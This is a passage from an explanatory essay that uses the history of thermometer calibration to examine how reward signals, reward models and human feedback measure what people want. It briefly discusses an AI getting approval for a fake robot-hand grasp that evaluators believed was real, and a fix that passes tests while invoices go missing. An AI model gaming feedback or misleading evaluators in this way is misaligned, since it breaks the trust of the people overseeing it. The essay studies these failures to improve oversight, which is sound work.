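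But this makes every signal right. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines the quantity it measures, the method is automatically valid. If "quality" only means passing these 40 tests, the 212 missing invoices can't show a flaw in the tests. Carl Hempel, another philosopher, complained that concepts would multiply without end. Adding a 41st test would create a new kind of quality, and last month's scores would no longer measure the same thing. The owner would still have to choose which fix to install. Bridgman later admitted that his early statement went too far when taken out of context, but his caution about extending a measurement to a new range is sound. Someone who applies a reward model trained on short answers to very long ones has changed the measurement and should check it again.

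A second answer is to pick any instrument and treat it as the standard. The physicist Ernst Mach came close to this in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*. Two earlier experimenters, Dulong and Petit, had written that the expansion of glass is far from uniform, and Mach asked by what criterion they could tell. Glass and air each expand unevenly when compared with the other. Mach thought "uniform" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a standard.

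Mach identified three conventions behind every temperature number. People chose volume as the sign of heat, a substance to measure, and a rule for turning its volumes into numbers. The rule determines whether the scale has a lowest temperature. On the usual scale, a gas loses the same amount of pressure with each degree of cooling, so its pressure would reach zero at −273°C. The chemist John Dalton proposed a scale on which every ten degrees of cooling divides the pressure by 1.0179. Repeated division never reaches zero, so Dalton's scale has no lowest temperature. Mach considered this scale admissible and warned against mistaking a property of the numbers for a property of heat.

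By this reasoning the shop owner could declare the unit tests to be the standard, and Fix A would then be the better fix. But then it's hard to say what would count as improving the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists raise the same objection about science in general. They ask why scientists try to reduce measurement error, and why newer procedures tend to be more accurate, if quantities have no values apart from the chosen procedure. An owner who adds a test for blank postcodes thinks the new tests are better than the old ones, not just different. Mach didn't think every choice was equally good either. He wanted a scale that people could construct accurately and that would be "universally comparable", which excludes many instruments.

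The third answer is that we still choose the standard, but we should choose the one that makes the laws of nature simplest. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued this way about time. Nobody can lay one hour beside another to see whether they are equal, so physicists call two durations equal when doing so keeps the laws of physics simple. If they used one person's pulse as the standard clock, they would have to explain why every pendulum on Earth slowed down whenever that person's heart sped up.

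The philosopher Hans Reichenbach developed the idea into a general account of coordination, the tying of a quantity to a procedure for measuring it. One of his examples is the rule that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. No experiment could test this, because a force that stretched everything equally would also stretch any rod used for checking. Reichenbach therefore treated the rule as a definition, neither true nor false. *Measurement in Science* presents such rules as links between theory and observation. *Coordination and Measurement* finds that some of them have a more basic role in his early work, where there is no magnitude to measure until they are in place.

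For the invoice bug, the owner would look for the signal that gives the simplest regularities. If expert approval is the standard, the rule that approved fixes still work six months later might cover most cases. If clicks are the standard, the rule would need a list of exceptions for faults that users can't see. This test picks the right signal here, but it isn't reliable. Defining a good answer as a long one would also give very simple laws, but they would be useless. A standard that simplifies one set of facts can complicate another. Bridgman pointed out that a driver could measure speed with the dashboard clock and the milestones going by. Under relativity, speeds measured this way have no upper limit, which seems simpler, but light then has infinite speed, which seems very odd. Physicists also had a body of mechanics that was worth keeping simple, and nobody has comparable laws of good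 code or good advice.

Realists give the fourth answer, that temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, so at most one of the three thermometers can be right where they disagree. On this view, accuracy means closeness to the true value, and different methods often give similar results because they respond to the same fact. It is also the natural view of the invoices, which either reached the customers or didn't. Realists can even grant that people choose their methods, provided that some choices pick out a real property. But the problem of nomic measurement is mainly a problem for realists, because believing that one thermometer is right doesn't help anyone find out which.

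### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc thought he could find out by making baths whose temperature he already knew. If he mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel, the mixture ought to be exactly halfway between them in temperature. One part of boiling water to three parts of freezing water should come a quarter of the way up. He could calculate the temperature of each mixture and see which thermometer came closest.

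De Luc's scale, which he published in 1772, ran from 0 to 80, so the halfway bath was at 40. These were the readings that he reported for it:

| Thermometer | Reading at a calculated 40 |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

Mercury won, and De Luc was delighted. Nature, he wrote, had certainly given us this mineral for making thermometers.

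The arithmetic assumes that water's specific heat is constant, meaning that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at every temperature. Suppose instead that warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 10% more heat near boiling than near freezing, with a steady increase in between. Hot water would then give up more heat per degree than cold water absorbs, and the equal mixture would settle at about 51.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. A thermometer that read exactly 50 in the mixture would pass De Luc's test but be wrong by more than a degree.

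Testing whether water's specific heat changes with temperature requires adding equal amounts of heat to water and measuring each rise in temperature. That again requires a thermometer that is accurate in the middle of the scale. Instead of relying on an untested assumption about mercury, De Luc was now relying on the untested assumption that water's specific heat is constant.

Theories of heat didn't help, because they gave different answers. Most of them treated heat as a fluid called caloric. Dalton noticed that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, and reasoned that the smaller volume had less room for caloric, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, using a rival version of the theory, concluded that the mixture must be cooler. Dalton wrote that mixing the two waters to find the true mean was "of little use" until someone settled whether the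 specific heat was constant.

In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to use caloric theory to work out which thermometer was correct. He argued that in a gas of density ρ, with an amount c of free caloric in each molecule, the pressure P is proportional to ρ²c² and the temperature T is proportional to ρc². P is therefore proportional to ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of the gas rises in proportion to its temperature, and an air thermometer gives the true scale. The derivation is valid, but only someone who already accepted Laplace's account of caloric had a reason to accept its conclusion, and physicists later abandoned caloric theory.

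Another, less theoretical argument for gases came from Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who found that all gases expand by about the same fraction when they warm by the same amount. Their expansion therefore seemed to depend on temperature alone, not on the particular gas. Chang replies that a quantity can depend on temperature alone without rising linearly with it.

A developer testing a model judge might repeat De Luc's mistake. The developer could take a correct program, plant five bugs in one copy and ten in another, and expect the judge to score the five-bug copy halfway between the correct program and the ten-bug copy. That expectation is right only if every bug does equal harm, and the developer would need a trustworthy measure of harm to know that.

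### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another in the same circumstances, a property he called comparability. This was a weaker requirement than showing that a thermometer gave the true temperature, which he didn't try to do. If a type of thermometer does give true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same bath, and anyone can check that without knowing how hot the bath is.

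Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. The table gives his readings for two kinds, and the last column shows the difference between them.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
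| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The tube expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently, so the reading depends partly on the glass. *High Temperatures*, a manual from the early twentieth century, gives 0.30 degrees as the largest difference Regnault found between the thermometers in the range from 0 to 100, where they stay close because they are set to agree at both ends. Above 100 the differences grow. The air thermometer readings in the first column only identify the baths. The evidence against mercury is in the last column, and it would be just as strong if the air thermometer were wrong.

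Regnault tested the air thermometer by varying the density of the air. He filled one thermometer with air at a pressure of about 763 millimeters of mercury at 0°C, and another at about 583. In baths from about 96 to 340 degrees, the largest difference between them was 0.29 degrees, in the hottest bath, where they read 339.68 and 339.39. Regnault concluded that above 100 degrees the air thermometer was the only instrument he could use with confidence, and decided to use no other.

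Regnault needed far less theory than De Luc or Laplace. He had to assume that two thermometers in the same bath are exposed to the same temperature, and that a bath has only one temperature at a time. The second assumption is a case of what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but without it, it would be hard to say what a thermometer measures.

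Making fewer assumptions narrows down what can have gone wrong. When a thermometer failed De Luc's test, the fault could lie with the liquid or with the assumption about water. When two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees in the same bath, there are far fewer possible explanations besides the thermometers themselves. Chang calls this method minimalist overdetermination, which means determining the same quantity more than once, with as few extra assumptions as possible, and seeing whether the results match.

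Regnault's air thermometer had thin connecting tubes, and he measured the temperature of the air in them with mercury thermometers, the instrument he had discredited. The NYU slides give several reasons why this was legitimate. The tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result, and mercury thermometers had no large errors at the temperatures involved. Regnault also judged comparability by whether the final readings agreed, however he had reached them.

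### What comparability leaves open

Thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. Comparability can therefore rule out a type of instrument, but it can't show that the remaining types measure the right thing. Mach quotes a textbook of his day that made this point about Regnault's choice, saying that the readings of air thermometers are comparable but nobody had proved that the pressure of a gas rises in proportion to temperature. Mach thought the complaint was confused, since he didn't believe there was a "real" scale for the air thermometer to match. Regnault's data can't settle this dispute, because a realist and Mach would expect the same readings.

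The test can also fail to pick a winner, either because no type passes or because two types pass but disagree with each other. Regnault found that an air thermometer and a sulfur dioxide thermometer differed by 2.95 degrees at about 320 degrees. If sulfur dioxide thermometers had agreed among themselves as closely as air thermometers did, the test would have given him no reason to prefer either scale.

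Something like this happened later on a much smaller scale. Regnault had found that thermometers filled with air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide agreed to within 0.2 degrees, which he regarded as the limit of his precision. Pierre Chappuis then made more precise comparisons at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. He found a systematic difference between nitrogen and hydrogen, with nitrogen reading about a hundredth of a degree higher between the two marks. *High Temperatures* concluded that a rigorous scale required choosing a gas, its starting pressure and how it was allowed to expand. The Bureau chose hydrogen, kept at constant volume. Convention settled this choice between instruments that differed by about a hundredth of a degree, but only after experiment had eliminated those that differed by six degrees.

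Later theory also supported Regnault's preference for air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale of temperature from the theory of heat engines. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits experiments by Thomson and James Joule with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree with this scale in practice. Scientists had used an imperfect standard to reach a better one, a process that Chang calls epistemic iteration. In 1847 Regnault had none of this and had to judge for himself when he had varied enough things, since, as Granados Mateo notes, one can always think of something else to vary.

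### Comparability for learned scorers

A trained model that turns raw data into a score is also an instrument, and we can check whether similar models would give the same reading. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) tried this with temperature, using public air-quality records that include humidity, the actual temperature and readings from several chemical sensors. Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer the temperature from partly overlapping sets of sensors. Both models learned from an early part of the records and predicted temperatures for a later part, with a time gap between the two.

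They performed about equally well on the usual checks. Their average errors were similar on both the early and the later data, their stated uncertainty matched their actual errors about equally well, and they got worse at a similar rate when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But when she compared their outputs for the same moments, the size and direction of the difference changed systematically with the temperature, much as the gap between readings from Regnault's two kinds of glass grew with heat.

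Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. Take any two models, m₁ and m₂, that the same learning process could equally well have produced. The measurement is stable if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity is supposed to mean the same thing. The ≈ sign allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. This differs from the usual test of robustness, in which researchers keep one model and disturb its inputs. Here they keep the input and swap the model. Average error can't reveal the problem, because two models can be wrong by the same amount on average while one reads high on hot days and the other reads low.

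The experiment is a small demonstration using two models that Žliobaitė chose to make the point. The models used different sensors, so they are arguably more like a mercury and an alcohol thermometer than like mercury in two kinds of glass. Whether they count as instruments of one type depends on which variations we regard as irrelevant, and Žliobaitė asks researchers to state this. She also holds that when two such models disagree, we may not call one valid and the other invalid, because the measurement is not well defined. That seems too strict for this dataset, which records the temperature, so anyone could check which model does better on hot days. Her rule is much more reasonable for reward models, which have no column of true values to check against.

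To run the same test on reward models, a developer trains several on the same human comparisons, changing only things that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and has them all score the same responses. The scores have no natural zero, so the developer should compare the gap each model gives between two responses. Suppose three models give gaps of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on a pair of ordinary answers, but 3.0, 0.4 and −0.9 on a pair written by a heavily trained assistant. On the second pair, the third model even ranks the answers in the opposite order from the other two. The models could still look accurate on held-out human choices if those choices involve only ordinary answers, just as mercury thermometers look accurate below 100 degrees. The developer therefore has to run the test on the kind of output that training eventually produces.

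If the reward models fail, their scores are a poor standard for that sort of output, but passing doesn't show that the scores are a good one. All three might prefer Fix A by 1.2 because they learned from users who clicked thumbs-up as soon as the export finished. Retraining with new random numbers would reproduce the mistake every time, but a different kind of signal, such as the expert's reading of the code, might expose it.

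It is also less safe to assume that an answer has a single level of quality than to assume, as Regnault did, that a bath has a single temperature. An accountant may need every invoice to go out, while a colleague who has to close the books tonight may mostly need the export to finish. If one reward model were trained on feedback from accountants and another on feedback from people in a hurry, they could score Fix A differently even if both worked correctly. Before treating the difference as an error, the developer would have to decide whose wishes the score should measure.

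## Treating every signal as evidence about a hidden target

Regnault compared thermometers in order to choose one. Statisticians can handle disagreeing instruments without choosing among them. They treat the target as a hidden variable, a quantity nobody observes, and every click, test result and instruction as evidence about it. A system built this way assigns a probability to each thing people might want and revises those probabilities as signals arrive.

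### A reward function as evidence

Even a hand-written reward function can count as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a destination quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximizes the function as written may drive straight into it.

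Inverse reward design treats the written function as a clue to the true one. It needs an observation model, an assumption about how the target produces the signals we see. Here the assumption is that designers tend to write functions that produce good behavior on the maps they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward, training maps) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average true reward that a robot would earn on the training maps by following the written function, and β describes how good the designer is at choosing a function. A designer with a β of 0 picks a function at random, while one with a very large β almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate for the true reward a probability based on how likely Alice would have been to write her function if that candidate were true.

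Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at the start. In one, lava is harmless, and in the other, crossing it costs 10. The training maps contained no lava, so both candidates explain Alice's function equally well and the odds stay even. Now the robot finds a shortcut across lava that would save time worth 2. The expected value of taking it is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = −3.

Going around is worth 0, so the robot goes around, although Alice never mentioned lava.

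This depends on the starting odds. If the harmful candidate had a probability of only 10%, the shortcut's expected value would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1, and the robot would cross. Maximizing expected value treats an uncertain reward like a known reward equal to the average. The researchers therefore used a more cautious rule in their experiments. They drew a sample of plausible rewards and had the robot choose the path whose lowest score across the sample was highest.

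In simple simulations the robot reliably avoided lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three familiar types. That made the inference harder, because the robot had to find a simple reward function that fitted behavior planned on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain that function was. The researchers acknowledge that the cautious rule would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

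Asking the designer questions can help more than caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never had reason to pick one in training. Her final function therefore gives no information about how much she dislikes them. Under the proposed method, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her first choice, but choosing the $8 one shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. In tests with simulated designers, a series of such questions often recovered the whole true reward.

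### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options, and translate each option into robot behavior so that a reward function can score it. A person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

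With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. Other signals differ in what the options are and what each option stands for.

| Signal | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors on show | That behavior |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | That behavior |
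| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | Stopping here or carrying on |
| Written reward | Every function the designer could have written | What the robot does with it in training |

The list of options determines what a choice reveals. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey perfectly by staying still. But a person who wanted it to stay still could have asked for that, so the robot can infer that it should keep moving.

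To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, which is correct if the signals are independent once the true reward is fixed. Suppose that either Fix A or Fix B for the invoice bug is better by 1, with even odds. Under the formula, a signal that favors one fix multiplies the odds for that fix by e^β. If the user's click and the reward model each have a β of 1 and favor A, and the expert has a β of 1.5 and favors B, the odds for A are e^(1 + 1 − 1.5), or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. But the reward model learned from such clicks. If it only repeats this one, we should count the two as one signal, and then B has a probability of 62%.

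This calculation gives none of the three signals special status. Somebody has to specify the values of β and whether the signals are independent, and the result depends on both. Agreement between signals can help estimate their errors, but only under further assumptions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

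### Assistance games

So far the person gives evidence and the system interprets it, but in an assistance game they act together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot aims to satisfy the human's wishes, not adopt them as its own, so if it notices that its owner wants coffee, it should make coffee for the owner rather than want some itself.

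Because both players gain when the robot understands the human, the human can benefit from teaching it. In one of the paper's examples, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.04, and the robot will probably infer a strong liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but a robot that recognizes the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for themselves at that moment would misread the hint.

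For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of these games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. Only the human sees the plan. A simulated human working alone completed about 71% of a house using 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human needed only 158 actions. When the assistant built walls too high and a person removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

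Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive, because the assistant earns the true reward rather than the person's approval. They suggest that in programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the assistant never sees. But someone has to calculate the true reward during training. In the Minecraft experiments, the assistant couldn't see the plan, but the program that trained it compared each block with the plan, adding 1 for a correct action and subtracting 1 for a wrong one. For the invoice bug, hidden tests that check only whether the export finishes would still reward Fix A.

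The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people pursue their goals. If that model is wrong, the assistant will misread people, however well it plans.

### Separating wants from mistakes

The observation model, rather than any signal, therefore has the privileged role, and nobody can check it directly against the target. Thermometer makers had the same problem with the law linking mercury's height to temperature. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is when the evidence is human behavior.

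They describe a person by two unknowns: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. We see only the resulting behavior π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly. Suppose a shop owner approves every fix that stops the crash, including Fix A, without checking the invoices. At least three interpretations fit this record.

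| Reading | What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Exports that finish, even if invoices go missing | Always picks the best option |
| Anti-rational | Exports that crash | Always picks the worst option |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit unrelated to any want |

The fourth reading, and the natural one, is that the owner wants every invoice to go out and mistakes a finished export for success. The record fits this reading no better than it fits the others. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the argument already assumes we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

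When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any reading that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior. The three readings in the table add almost nothing to that description. The fully rational one adds only "give a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else", and the anti-rational one reverses two signs. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.

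A sensible reading is probably longer, because it has to include facts about human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to specify the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible reading is longer but don't prove it, and their whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which that reading is a single symbol. But even if the sensible reading is short, reversing both the wants and the planner gives a reading of about the same length with exactly opposite wants, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

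In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think four tens unlikely. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and call because his confidence convinces her that he has them. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Looking at how she decided could help, since she would be working out the odds from the cards in the first case and studying Bob in the second. But an observer would still have to know which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

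People do work out what others want, often correctly and in agreement with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about human wants and rationality that people couldn't have learned from behavior alone. A weak assumption, that people get what they want more often than chance, is enough to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent readings, but not the fully rational one, in which the owner wanted everything that happened, including the 212 missing invoices. Ruling out that reading requires a specific claim about what the owner failed to notice, and this is the hard case for a developer who trains on clicks.

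Experimenting on users can help in some cases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well they seem to work, while the AI system sees only the choices. Suppose the user recognizes 90% of successes but also mistakes half of all failures for successes. Two options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time will then seem to succeed 82% and 66% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed 82% and 66% of the time, and the paper proves that no amount of observation can tell these two users apart.

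Other biases are easier to expose. If the system deliberately makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user stops choosing it, while a confident user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But this test can't detect a user who misses some successes and sees every failure correctly, because that user reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. The test works only because Biechy and colleagues have specified how each kind of user learns. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the record includes every such experiment.

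### Three replies

One option is to choose an action that is acceptable for every target that remains possible. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) represents each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that could have produced it. Combining several pieces leaves only the rewards that belong to every set. For each action, the method finds the largest loss under any remaining reward, compared with the best action for that reward. It then picks the action whose largest loss is smallest.

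In the lava example, suppose the penalty for crossing could be anything from 0 to 10. Crossing loses up to 8 compared with staying out, and staying out loses at most the 2 that the shortcut is worth. The robot should therefore stay out, and the most Alice could lose through her silence about lava is 2. If the unknown ground might also hold treasure worth up to 10, staying out could lose 12 while entering could still lose only 8, so the robot should enter under this rule. Under the cautious rule from inverse reward design, it would have stayed out, because that rule compares only worst outcomes and doesn't count missed opportunities.

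The method handles uncertainty about the reward once we have decided how rewards lead to feedback. One version assumes that a demonstration is the best possible behavior, while another assumes only that it falls short of the best by at most some amount t. A larger t makes the assumption easier to believe but leaves more rewards consistent with the demonstration. If we put no limit on people's mistakes, the feedback doesn't rule out any rewards.

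*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) focuses on one source of error, which is that people give feedback on what they think the AI did rather than what it did. In the robot-hand experiment, if we know that the people who approved the fake grasp believed it was real, we can count their approval as approval of real grasps and train the robot to make those.

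They describe each behavior as a list of features and assume that its value is the sum of its features' values. Suppose the shop owner cares about two features, that the export finishes and that every invoice goes out. Fix A has only the first, but the owner believes it has both and gives it 8 points. This shows that the two features are worth 8 together, but not how much each is worth. If the owner then sees an export that finishes but visibly leaves out invoices, and gives it 1 point, finishing is worth 1 and sending every invoice is worth 7. Fix A's real value is therefore 1, and Fix B, which has both features, is worth 8.

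Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features, as they do after the second question. Developers would also need to know what evaluators believe. With the invoice bug, a developer who wrongly thought the owner had noticed the missing invoices would conclude that the owner didn't mind them. Few developers could specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but the paper shows that a more flexible model of those beliefs can be good enough. It suggests building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but doesn't test this.

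Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose stating the necessary assumptions openly. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't determine. One example is that a shop owner doesn't want to lose invoices. Stating this assumption doesn't make it true, but it lets other people object to it, which is harder when the assumption is hidden in a value of β.

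### Anchors

Behavior depends on two unknowns, so fixing one makes it possible to estimate the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists studied professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how the server thought different serves affected the chance of winning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards lead to behavior from cases where the rewards are known. Both methods need some cases in which the reward isn't in doubt.

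An anchor is a signal whose relation to the target we assume, so that we can estimate the errors of other signals. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one to estimate which Twitter notifications people valued. Users could click, reply or watch a video, but people also click out of curiosity and reply in anger. The anchor was a "See less often" button, which the researchers assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

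Write V = 1 if the user values the notification and A = 1 if the user presses the button. B stands for all the other recorded behaviors, and W for those among them that directly affect whether the user presses it, such as opening the notification to see what it is. The method requires four things of the anchor:

1. We know P(V = 1 | A = 1), the probability that a user values a notification after pressing the button on it. Milli and colleagues set this to 0.
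2. Whatever the other behaviors are, the probability of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued notifications.
3. Pressing the button doesn't affect the other behaviors.
4. Once a user has pressed the button, W gives no further information about V. Setting the probability in the first condition to exactly 0 guarantees this.

They prove that these conditions determine the probability that a user values a notification given any combination of behaviors, provided we also know how often each combination occurs, what share of notifications users value overall, and how common W is among valued and unvalued notifications.

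In a simplified example with invented numbers, users value half of all notifications and press the button on 5% of all notifications. They press it only on notifications they don't value, so the press rate among those is 10%. Among notifications that users clicked, the press rate is 3%. If clicking doesn't itself affect whether users press the button, 30% of the clicked notifications were unvalued, so a clicked notification has a 70% chance of being one the user values.

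But people often click to find out what a notification is before they reject it. If that raises the rate among clicked, unvalued notifications to 15%, only 3/15 of the clicked ones were unvalued, and the chance of value is 80%. The result therefore depends on which behaviors we think affect which others, as well as on the anchor. Milli and colleagues tried three versions on the same three days of data, with these estimates of the probability of value after each behavior:

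| Behavior | All behaviors independent, given value | Clicking and opening don't affect the button | Clicking and opening affect the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The data count against the first version, because most of its estimates came out negative, which is impossible for a probability. The researchers replaced these with 0. They rejected the second version because, with the overall chance of value set at 0.5, it implied that clicking on a notification made it less likely that the user valued it. They expected the opposite, found that users tended to click or open before pressing the button, and added that connection. The correction is sensible, but it means that their expectations about clicks helped determine which model they used to estimate what clicks were worth.

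They also needed to know how common clicking and opening were among valued and unvalued notifications. To estimate this, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the ones the algorithm chose. They call this method rough because an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

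The anchor needs a justification from outside the model. Milli and colleagues point out that people use Twitter's "favorite" button to bookmark posts and end conversations, not only to mark posts they value, so it is a less natural anchor than it might seem. The way to learn more about why people press buttons is to ask them. The researchers list other evidence that could support or undermine the finished measure, such as whether it predicts survey answers and whether more people complain or leave once the platform optimizes for it. Their study checked only whether the estimates fitted together as expected.

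Someone might also press "See less often" on a notification they value, such as welcome news about a friend that arrives during a meeting. In the invented example, suppose that one press in five falls on a valued notification. The press rates are then 2% for valued notifications and 8% for unvalued ones, and if clicking doesn't affect the button, a clicked notification has an 83% chance of being valued instead of 70%. The counts of clicks and presses are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell which assumption is right, but can try several assumptions and report how much the answer changes.

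An anchor requires much less trust than a gold reward model, whose every score counts as the truth. Milli and colleagues rely only on what it means when somebody presses one particular button. Their method allows for the fact that most people who dislike a notification never press it. For the invoice bug, a thumbs-up would be a poor anchor, because the owner can give one without knowing what happened to the invoices. A customer's complaint about a missing invoice would be much better. Few customers will complain, but those who do are probably right, and the owner can check by looking up their invoices.

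## What agreement between signals can show

Developers often have no good anchor, only several graders that agree on some answers and disagree on others. They may still hope to infer which answers are right from the agreement, since graders that separately reach the same verdict seem more likely to be right. This works under certain conditions, and the hardest to meet is that the graders don't make the same mistakes.

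### Agreement between different methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed rules for testing a measure through agreement. They distinguished reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, from convergent validity, which is agreement between two very different ones. Regnault's comparability test checked reliability, as does retraining a reward model on the same clicks. By contrast, an expert's reading of the code and a count of the invoices sent have little in common except the fix itself, so if they agree, the fix is the most likely reason.

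Campbell and Fiske also asked for discriminant validity, meaning that a measure shouldn't follow measures of something else too closely. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. Suppose an expert and a model judge each grade 500 coding answers for correctness and for friendliness, with these invented results:

| Pair of grades | Correlation |
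|---|---|
| Expert's correctness, judge's correctness | 0.45 |
| Expert's correctness, expert's friendliness | 0.10 |
| Judge's correctness, judge's friendliness | 0.70 |

The judge's correctness grades follow its own friendliness grades more closely than they follow the expert's correctness grades. The two traits hardly go together in the expert's grades, so the judge is probably recording one general impression twice. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this, because 0.45 looks respectable by itself. The comparison still relies on the expert, who might have the opposite bias and mark down correct answers for being friendly.

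### Accuracy without an answer key

Latent-class methods estimate each grader's accuracy from agreement rates. They assume that every item belongs to a hidden class, such as "right" or "wrong", and that each grader's verdict is a noisy measurement of that class.

Suppose graders A, B and C mark the same answers right or wrong. Half of the answers really are right, and each grader makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so that once we know whether an answer is right, A's verdict on it tells us nothing more about B's. Write a, b and c for the graders' accuracies and AB for the rate at which A and B agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

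AB = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which rearranges to 2AB − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying the equations for AB and AC and dividing by the one for BC removes b and c:

(2a − 1)² = (2AB − 1)(2AC − 1) / (2BC − 1).

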